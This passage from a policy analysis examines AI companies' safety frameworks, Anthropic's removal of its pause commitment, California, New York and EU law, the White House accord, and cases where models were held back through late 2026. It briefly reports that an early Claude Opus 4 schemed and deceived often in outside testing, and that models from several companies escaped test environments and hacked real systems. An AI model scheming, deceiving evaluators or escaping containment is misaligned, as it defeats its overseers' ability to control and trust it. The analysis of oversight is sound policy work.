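A better defence is that Anthropic had the power to revise the policy. But if a company can withdraw any commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, no voluntary framework contains a binding promise, and Anthropic's staff should not have described theirs as one. Karnofsky thought commitments didn't need to be ironclad because the embarrassment of falling short would push a company to act. Embarrassment did help with jailbreaks, but it was not enough to preserve a promise that might have delayed Anthropic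 by years.

### How reviewers judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for a company that expected to miss its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

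They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They doubted that disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

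Their overall view depends on believing that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who saw even a one in four chance of Anthropic keeping the promise would count its removal as a much larger loss. They wrote that under the current policy Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", and they thought the company could have offered more in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

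Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was more concerned with trust. He wrote that the change broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions", and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The broken promise matters more under a flexible policy, because the public has to trust the people who use the flexibility. His companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, includes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter asked where he had said so in advance.

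SaferAI gave Anthropic credit for explaining its reasoning publicly. The AI Safety Index panel raised Anthropic's grade despite the complaint that weaker pause pledges had undermined frameworks across the industry.

Version 3.0 made Anthropic considerably more transparent, because Risk Reports reveal more about what happens inside the company than the old policy required. But it also removed most of the assurance that Anthropic would stop.

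Williams and Freund also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign for laws to solve it, and found Anthropic's efforts weaker than its own argument required. Anthropic has since done more. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include audits, evaluators embedded in companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he attached no threshold to that promise.

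### Did other companies follow Anthropic?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The Index panel's complaint could suggest that this has happened, but the dates only partly support that interpretation.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
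| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes a pause optional, and writes that following its framework may depend on others |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes it easier to match other developers' weaker security |
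| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its unilateral promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Meta | Replaces an instruction to stop with conditions for continuing |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their competitor provisions about a year before version 3.0, so they can't have been following it. They could have been following Anthropic's earlier clause, from October 2024, but they might equally have drawn on METR's 2023 proposal or reached the same idea under the same commercial pressure.

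Meta revised its framework six weeks after Anthropic did. Anthropic's revision could have had some influence on Meta's, but a large company probably begins such a revision more than six weeks before publishing it, and Meta's new conditions don't resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI kept its instruction to halt development at the Critical level.

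## Can the law hold companies to their frameworks?

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the company still decides what to promise in it. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by committing companies that sign it not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, regardless of how their own frameworks are worded. Neither the California law nor the Code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

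| | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Does it require a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only if the company's framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Apparently only if the company's framework does |
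| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for signatories, if the risk is unacceptable |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Nobody | None | No |

### What the laws require

SB 53 applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, implement and publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches several subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A company would break the law by publishing no thresholds, but probably not by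 publishing vague ones, because the law requires a description and sets no standard for how precise it must be.

The penalty clause gives these descriptions some force. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty, based on the severity of the violation, for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General can sue, so members of the public who relied on a promise to halt can't use this clause to enforce it.

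Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required independent auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether each company had followed its protocol. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists other changes, including a maximum penalty lowered from $10 million and an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Without the audits, the Attorney General depends more on insiders to learn of a breach. The law protects employees who report breaches and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

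The bill that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. But Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The ban appears to be gone from the amended version of March 2026, which closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. Davis Polk notes that an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General.

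Unlike anything in SB 53, the ban would have let a prosecutor argue that a release was unreasonably dangerous even if the company had fully followed its framework. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court, rather than the company, would have decided what it meant.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the Seoul pledge. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must explain why models within the limits they set are acceptably safe, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must reduce it before they continue developing, selling or using the model. That can mean withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market.

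Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act itself is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it controls severe risks. The Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which matters more to a halt than any fine. Signatories propose their own tiers and judge their own models first, which is the weak point. But the Commission's AI Office could object to phrases like "meaningful uplift", which hardly seem measurable, while California's Attorney General probably couldn't.

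### Would a broken promise count as a violation?

Suppose a model crosses the threshold for cyberattack capability in its company's framework before the safeguards are ready, and the company carries on training. The table shows how California's penalty clause would probably apply to three versions of the company's promise.

| What the company does | "We will halt" | "We will consider halting" | "We may consider halting" |
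|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that the model has crossed the threshold, and never discusses a halt | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| Finds that the model has crossed the threshold, discusses a halt and decides against it | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Concludes that the model is below the threshold, though outside testers disagree | Depends on how measurable the threshold is | Depends on how measurable the threshold is | No violation |

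Under the first wording, the Attorney General has to prove that the model crossed the threshold and that training continued. Under the second, the company would have a good defence if the minutes of one meeting showed that it had considered pausing. Anthropic's promise that it "would strongly consider pausing" is of this second kind. Under the third, nothing the company did could count as a breach.

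The bottom row matters most in practice, because a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to find that its model falls below the threshold. A firm promise to halt is only as enforceable as the threshold that triggers it. If the threshold is a score on a named test, the Attorney General can have someone run the test. If it is a "holistic judgment", the company's own experts can testify that they made the judgment honestly, and a court would probably be reluctant to overrule them.

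SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their frameworks. This rule applies however a framework is worded, but it doesn't require a company to do anything safer. A company that has written only that it "may consider halting" can keep training, as long as it doesn't claim to have stopped.

A signatory to the EU code would find it harder to defend itself on the same facts. If its own criteria put the model's risk above the acceptable level, the code requires it to fix the problem before continuing, and it couldn't rely on having written "may" in its framework. It could still argue that the risk was acceptable.

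In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before OpenAI deploys such a system internally at large scale, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex unable to do. The Attorney General's office wouldn't comment on whether it was investigating.

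A watchdog's allegation doesn't establish a violation, and OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it after the fact and ran the tests that showed the exception applied. The provision was also one of the more specific in any framework, so a prosecutor would find it even harder to win a dispute over "appropriate" safeguards.

SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that sees a model approaching a threshold can therefore rewrite the threshold right away. The law makes such a change public, which has some value, but doesn't prevent it.

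### Do fines encourage weaker promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, but not for making weak ones, gives them a reason to promise less. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the fine.

In California, the financial risk of making a firm promise to halt must be slight. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to qualify as a large developer, earns in less than 18 hours. Suppose its lawyers see a 10% chance, an invented figure, that it will one day break the promise. The expected fine is then at most $100,000 if the breach counts as one violation. A prosecutor might argue that each day of forbidden training is a separate violation, which would make the total much larger, but the penalty clause doesn't specify how to count violations. The company would probably worry more about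 the embarrassment of losing a lawsuit brought by the state than about the fine.

European fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €60 million. But softening a framework's wording protects a company less in Europe, because the duty not to proceed comes from the code. The company would gain more by setting lenient risk tiers. The incentive to weaken a promise would be strongest under a law that combined European fines with California's self-written duties, which neither place has enacted.

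There is little evidence that fines have weakened the frameworks. Most of the retreats came before SB 53 took effect, so companies were evidently willing to weaken their promises when they faced no legal penalty for breaking them. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, the month California enacted the law. Anticipation could have played a part, but the company had been moving in that direction since February. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, which looks suspicious, but the reasons Holden Karnofsky gave at length were competition and the difficulty of the security requirements.

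### Separate documents for regulators

A company can also avoid legal risk by keeping its ambitious promises in one document and its legal obligations in another. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It includes risks that Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. Because the documents are separate, California can't automatically enforce a promise to pause made in the voluntary policy.

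OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework explicitly requires a halt in development, but its Frontier Governance Framework explicitly prohibits only deployment. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would break the first document but might not break the second.

It is unclear whether a court would enforce OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or the document it published to comply with the law. OpenAI could argue that "its own frontier AI framework" means the compliance document. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that a company can't advertise a promise to halt and then disown it in court. If that argument failed, the prosecutor could still use the ban on misleading statements, though the good-faith exemption would make such a case difficult.

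Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A legal text has to use the law's definitions, and a company may be more willing to try an ambitious policy if failure isn't an offence. But this leaves the firmest promise to stop in the less clearly enforceable document. California could solve this by requiring companies to follow the stricter document wherever the two conflict, although some would respond by withdrawing the stricter one.

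### The federal government and the White House accord

The state laws might not last. President Trump signed an order in late 2025 meant to curtail state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bill in Congress that would override some of them for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws and has contested every attempt since December 2025. Congress has more power to override state laws than the president has alone.

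The administration's alternative is voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

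None of the four layers includes a threshold or a duty to halt. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are sufficient. A company with lax controls that worked as designed would pass. Still, the accord commits companies to outside audits and a board committee, and many of their frameworks lack both. An auditor's report that a company had ignored its own threshold would also be valuable evidence for California's Attorney General, if it were disclosed outside the board.

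### What would Amodei's proposals change?

Two months after signing the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger rules. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He argued that one company's defection could endanger the public even if every other company behaved safely.

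His outline has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
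- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. To limit pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. According to Parekh's follow-up post (2026), a qualified agency would run a system that blocks models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their abilities. Parekh likened the combination to a licence to train.

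This proposal would add an outside arbiter to the Seoul pledge. The government would decide whether the risk was tolerable. A company couldn't avoid a halt by writing "may" in its framework, or by pointing to a careless rival, since the rival would face the same rule. The proposal is also consistent with Anthropic's reason for abandoning its own pause commitment, which was that a company acting alone only falls behind. A sceptic might reply that it is easier to support a law that may never pass than to keep a promise.

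The proposals don't yet solve the problem of how to measure risk. "Unacceptable risk to the public" is no more precise than most of the phrases in the frameworks, and an agency would have the same difficulties with uplift trials and saturated tests as the companies do. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would at least let companies and the public challenge the agency's reasoning. Unlike a company, an agency loses no revenue when it orders a delay, but it could come under political pressure or depend on the companies for expertise.

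Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with regulations. Zvi Mowshowitz supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives "do not line up". The power to stop a model before a catastrophe is much better protection than the threat of a lawsuit afterward.

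OpenAI's leaders published their own essay within hours of Amodei's. They called for shared limits on AI capability, to be raised only as companies proved their safeguards, but Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

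## Have companies held back models when safeguards fell short?

Companies have held back several models since 2025, but written commitments to halt seldom influenced those decisions much. The closest example of a hold based on such a commitment is OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026, and OpenAI released that model the following month. Most of the other prominent cases involve Anthropic, and all of its holds came after it had dropped its promise to pause.

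| Case | What the framework required | What happened | Who decided | A halt commitment at work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards, unless Anthropic could show that the model was well short of its weapons threshold | Release with the stronger safeguards | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its policy | No, because the safeguards were ready |
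| Grok 4, July 2025 | Nothing binding, since xAI had only a draft | Release, with cyber results above the draft's thresholds | xAI | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy | Access for selected organisations only | Anthropic | No, a voluntary hold |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No role for the government | Suspension within a week of launch | The US government | No, an outside order |
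| Astra, August 2026 | A halt in development at the Critical level | A pause in some work, then release in September | OpenAI | Partly |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A delay only under certain conditions about competitors | A delay of at least six weeks before training | Anthropic | No, a voluntary hold |

### Two releases in 2025

From October 2024, according to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. In May 2025, it couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. In internal tests, the model advised novices better than earlier models had, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it might be possible to make something like COVID with the model's help.

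Anthropic released the model with its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. It called this step "precautionary and provisional", and could have relaxed the protections if later tests had cleared the model. The if-then scheme worked in a doubtful case, when a company under commercial pressure has the most reason to decide that its model is safe. But the safeguards were ready, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if they had been six months late.

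Anthropic's original policy required it to define tests for the next safety level first, but it had dropped that requirement in March. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version without having Apollo test it again. None of the policy's thresholds covered deception, so the policy didn't require Anthropic to act on Apollo's advice.

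xAI had no adopted framework at all when it released Grok 4 that July, five months after the Seoul deadline. The model exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's February draft, though xAI may have set them too low. The draft let outsiders notice what had happened, but it gave nobody a duty to act on it.

### Holds and an outside order in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its hacking ability had increased sharply. It gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

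The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months earlier, and hacking was not among the four capabilities in the new version. Under its written thresholds alone, the company could have sold the model to everyone.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, says the company released the withheld model "anyway". That is a little unfair, because an if-then commitment is supposed to lead a company to hold a model back, build safeguards and then release it. But Anthropic's policy set no standard for safeguards against hacking, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company ended the two-month wait because the safeguards were good enough or because it didn't want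 to wait longer.

By 16 June, the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models. This is the only case in the table where someone other than the developer stopped a model, and it suggests withdrawal can be quick. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off its customers within days, so practical difficulty is a poor excuse for a framework that promises only to review safeguards after they fail.

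The order is weaker evidence about who should hold that power. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, so the company's relations with the government were already strained. If a government can halt a model without a published threshold, the public can't easily tell whether safety was the reason. The same problem arises when a company privately decides to carry on. The order also didn't keep Anthropic's models off the market permanently. According to Zinner, the company's newest released model by November was Claude Mythos 5.2.

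Astra is a better test of a written promise, because OpenAI's framework called for halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only part of the work. The promise seems to have contributed to an expensive interruption, but on terms the company worked out as it went along.

### What followed when Anthropic declared its threshold met?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the one most closely tied to the few promises of delay left in its policy. In August 2026, the company published a *Risk Report* (2026) in which it assessed, among other things, how close it was to that threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read:

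- In the public version, Anthropic credited AI with a significant speed-up of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe this as roughly two instead of less than two.

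Anthropic's public sentence was defensible if taken literally, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company believed its estimate was probably high. But a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold, when the company considered it plausible that it had passed a factor of two. Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold only if they learn about doubts like these, and here they learned about them three months later, from an evaluator with special access.

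METR's estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which a small team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

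People drew different conclusions from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met.

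Very little followed automatically. Under the current policy, the main consequences are an external review and a delay. The review applies if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and the delay applies if the conditions about competitors hold.

The wording of the declaration makes even these duties uncertain. The policy calls a *model* highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold. But Anthropic based its declaration on future models and its overall rate of progress, and it had just decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met without identifying a model that met it, so it isn't clear that the duty to get an external review applied to any model. The promises of delay could still apply, since they also cover models that Anthropic is about to develop.

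Anthropic should have to explain its position in its next Risk Report, because the policy requires each report to discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds and whether its safeguards meet the corresponding standards. Reports are due every three to six months, so the next one should appear by the end of February 2027.

### What did Anthropic delay in November?

On 30 November, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release, but the article describes a delay to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company was holding back a model's public release and limiting its use by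 employees. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

Lotz is right about the six weeks. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The confusion probably arose because Amodei also described two other holds, in a passage that Johnson quotes.

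| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | No period given | To continue testing and to strengthen monitoring and controls |

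Eadicicco's report of a pause in general release was therefore also correct, but it concerned a separate decision. The pause in releases is the closest of the three to an ordinary halt in deployment, since Anthropic delayed some launches after finding that a safeguard was below the standard it wanted. The delay to pretraining is more unusual because the model didn't exist yet, so nobody could have tested it for dangerous capabilities. A company that acts this early avoids having to protect a dangerous model before the necessary safeguards are ready.

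Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay to pretraining. He described it as proactive, a way for the company to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay followed a summer in which, Johnson notes, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Nolan also reports rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though the company hasn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Neither report contradicts Amodei, since a company can become more cautious after a bad summer without reacting to any one event, but the public has only his word for his explanation.

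Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans, so the people who can judge the progress unsatisfactory are also responsible for the plans that a longer delay would hold up. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a limited check on them because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

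### How much difference do six weeks make?

Anthropic put considerable effort into using the time. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, lists some of the work:

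- finding and fixing security flaws;
- building highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models;
- cleaning the data and exercises used in training;
- replacing outside software with software written in-house.

But Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale research. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that this would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run takes 13 weeks and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result by two-thirds each year. Six weeks of research would then cut it by about 12% (1 − 3^(−6/52) ≈ 0.12). That would shorten the run by about a week and a half, so the model would be four and a half weeks late instead of six. If AI tools have doubled the pace of that research, six weeks of it would cut the computing power by about 22% (1 − 9^(−6/52) ≈ 0.22). The run would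 be almost three weeks shorter, making up about half of the delay.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is presumably so small because most of the research that leads to those capabilities continues during the delay.

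Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Because the wait applies to every model, it can add up to a longer delay than a long wait that applies to a single training run.

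These estimates measure how much the delay slows AI progress, but its main stated purpose was to let Anthropic improve security and alignment before training the next model. If six weeks of work stop somebody from stealing that model, the delay was worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much the security had improved, and Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the details.

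A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and would then have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. The outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside Anthropic may be a better safeguard. Johnson reports that they have "employee-like access" to the company's models. They could probably tell whether Anthropic had postponed a planned training run, though that helps the public only if they are free to publish what they find.

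### Does a voluntary delay make written promises less necessary?

In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, beyond bringing in the evaluators. A month later Anthropic did slow down, although no rule clearly required it to, which is a point in favour of relying on judgment.

But the delay weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise. In February, the company argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In November, it accepted a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" without waiting for anybody else, even though competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that Anthropic could have made a smaller promise, such as not to begin pretraining a new generation until it had met a stated security standard, with any delay limited to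 three months. It doesn't show that the company could have survived the years-long pause that Holden Karnofsky feared.

Such a promise would also have required Anthropic to specify the standard. Amodei wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". When training starts in January or later, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic reached that standard, lowered it or stopped waiting to reach it.

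It is also hard to know whether Anthropic would do the same again. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, and days before that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Public pressure may have contributed to the delay, and it may be weaker next time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading in a new stock is weak evidence. A short pause is easier for a company to promise if it costs little, but we can also infer less from it about what the company would do when stopping is expensive.

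On balance, the delay strengthens the case for written commitments. A leading company was able to stop something important for a few weeks, so companies have one less excuse for promising nothing. Outsiders also can't check whether the company restarted for the right reasons. Amodei seems to accept some of this, since he calls Anthropic's voluntary measures "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

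### Would the companies pause together?

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all given conditional support to a coordinated pause, but the AI Safety Index objected that their proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would adjudicate.

Johnson reports that Anthropic's Amodei has since proposed a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If Congress gave it the power, the center would decide when a pause was warranted. Amodei wants models blocked when their capabilities pass certain thresholds and their safety hasn't kept up, but he hasn't proposed specific thresholds.

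OpenAI's latest position is in some ways the reverse, since the shared capability limits its leaders proposed the same day roughly indicate when to halt, but nobody is in place to enforce them. Neither company has promised to stop for long if the others refuse to.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains this reluctance with rough numbers. In the commenter's example, Anthropic believes that rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it, but only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice, even though a 20% chance of disaster is an excellent reason to want everyone to slow down.

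But every company can believe this about itself. If OpenAI also thinks its own chance is 80% and Anthropic's is 60%, both will sincerely support a joint pause but keep going without one. We can therefore learn little from their statements about whether either would stop. The reasoning is also weaker for short delays, as Anthropic's own conduct suggests, because a company that is more than six weeks ahead can wait six weeks without losing the lead.

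### Models held back in private

The public record probably misses many decisions to hold back a model, because a company can cancel a training run, keep a model in-house or postpone a launch without announcing it. Two of Anthropic's three holds, the paused releases and the restricted internal model, are examples. Amodei mentioned them in an essay after the fact, and the passage that Johnson quotes doesn't name the models. If Amodei had left that passage out, outsiders might never have learned about either hold.

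Companies also choose which holds to publicise. They have reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible, but may not want to announce one that reveals a serious security weakness. They can also present an ordinary technical delay as a safety measure. It is at least as hard to find cases where a model crossed an internal threshold and the company released it anyway, because outsiders see only a normal launch unless the company publishes its test results, as happened with Grok 4. So nobody can work out from public cases how often companies stop when they should.

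Anthropic's Risk Reports fill part of this gap. The August report has a section on unreleased models and discusses a system called "Model 2" alongside Claude Mythos 5. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. But these rules apply to models that the company is using, so they don't require it to disclose a model that it finished but chose not to use, or a training run that it decided not to start.
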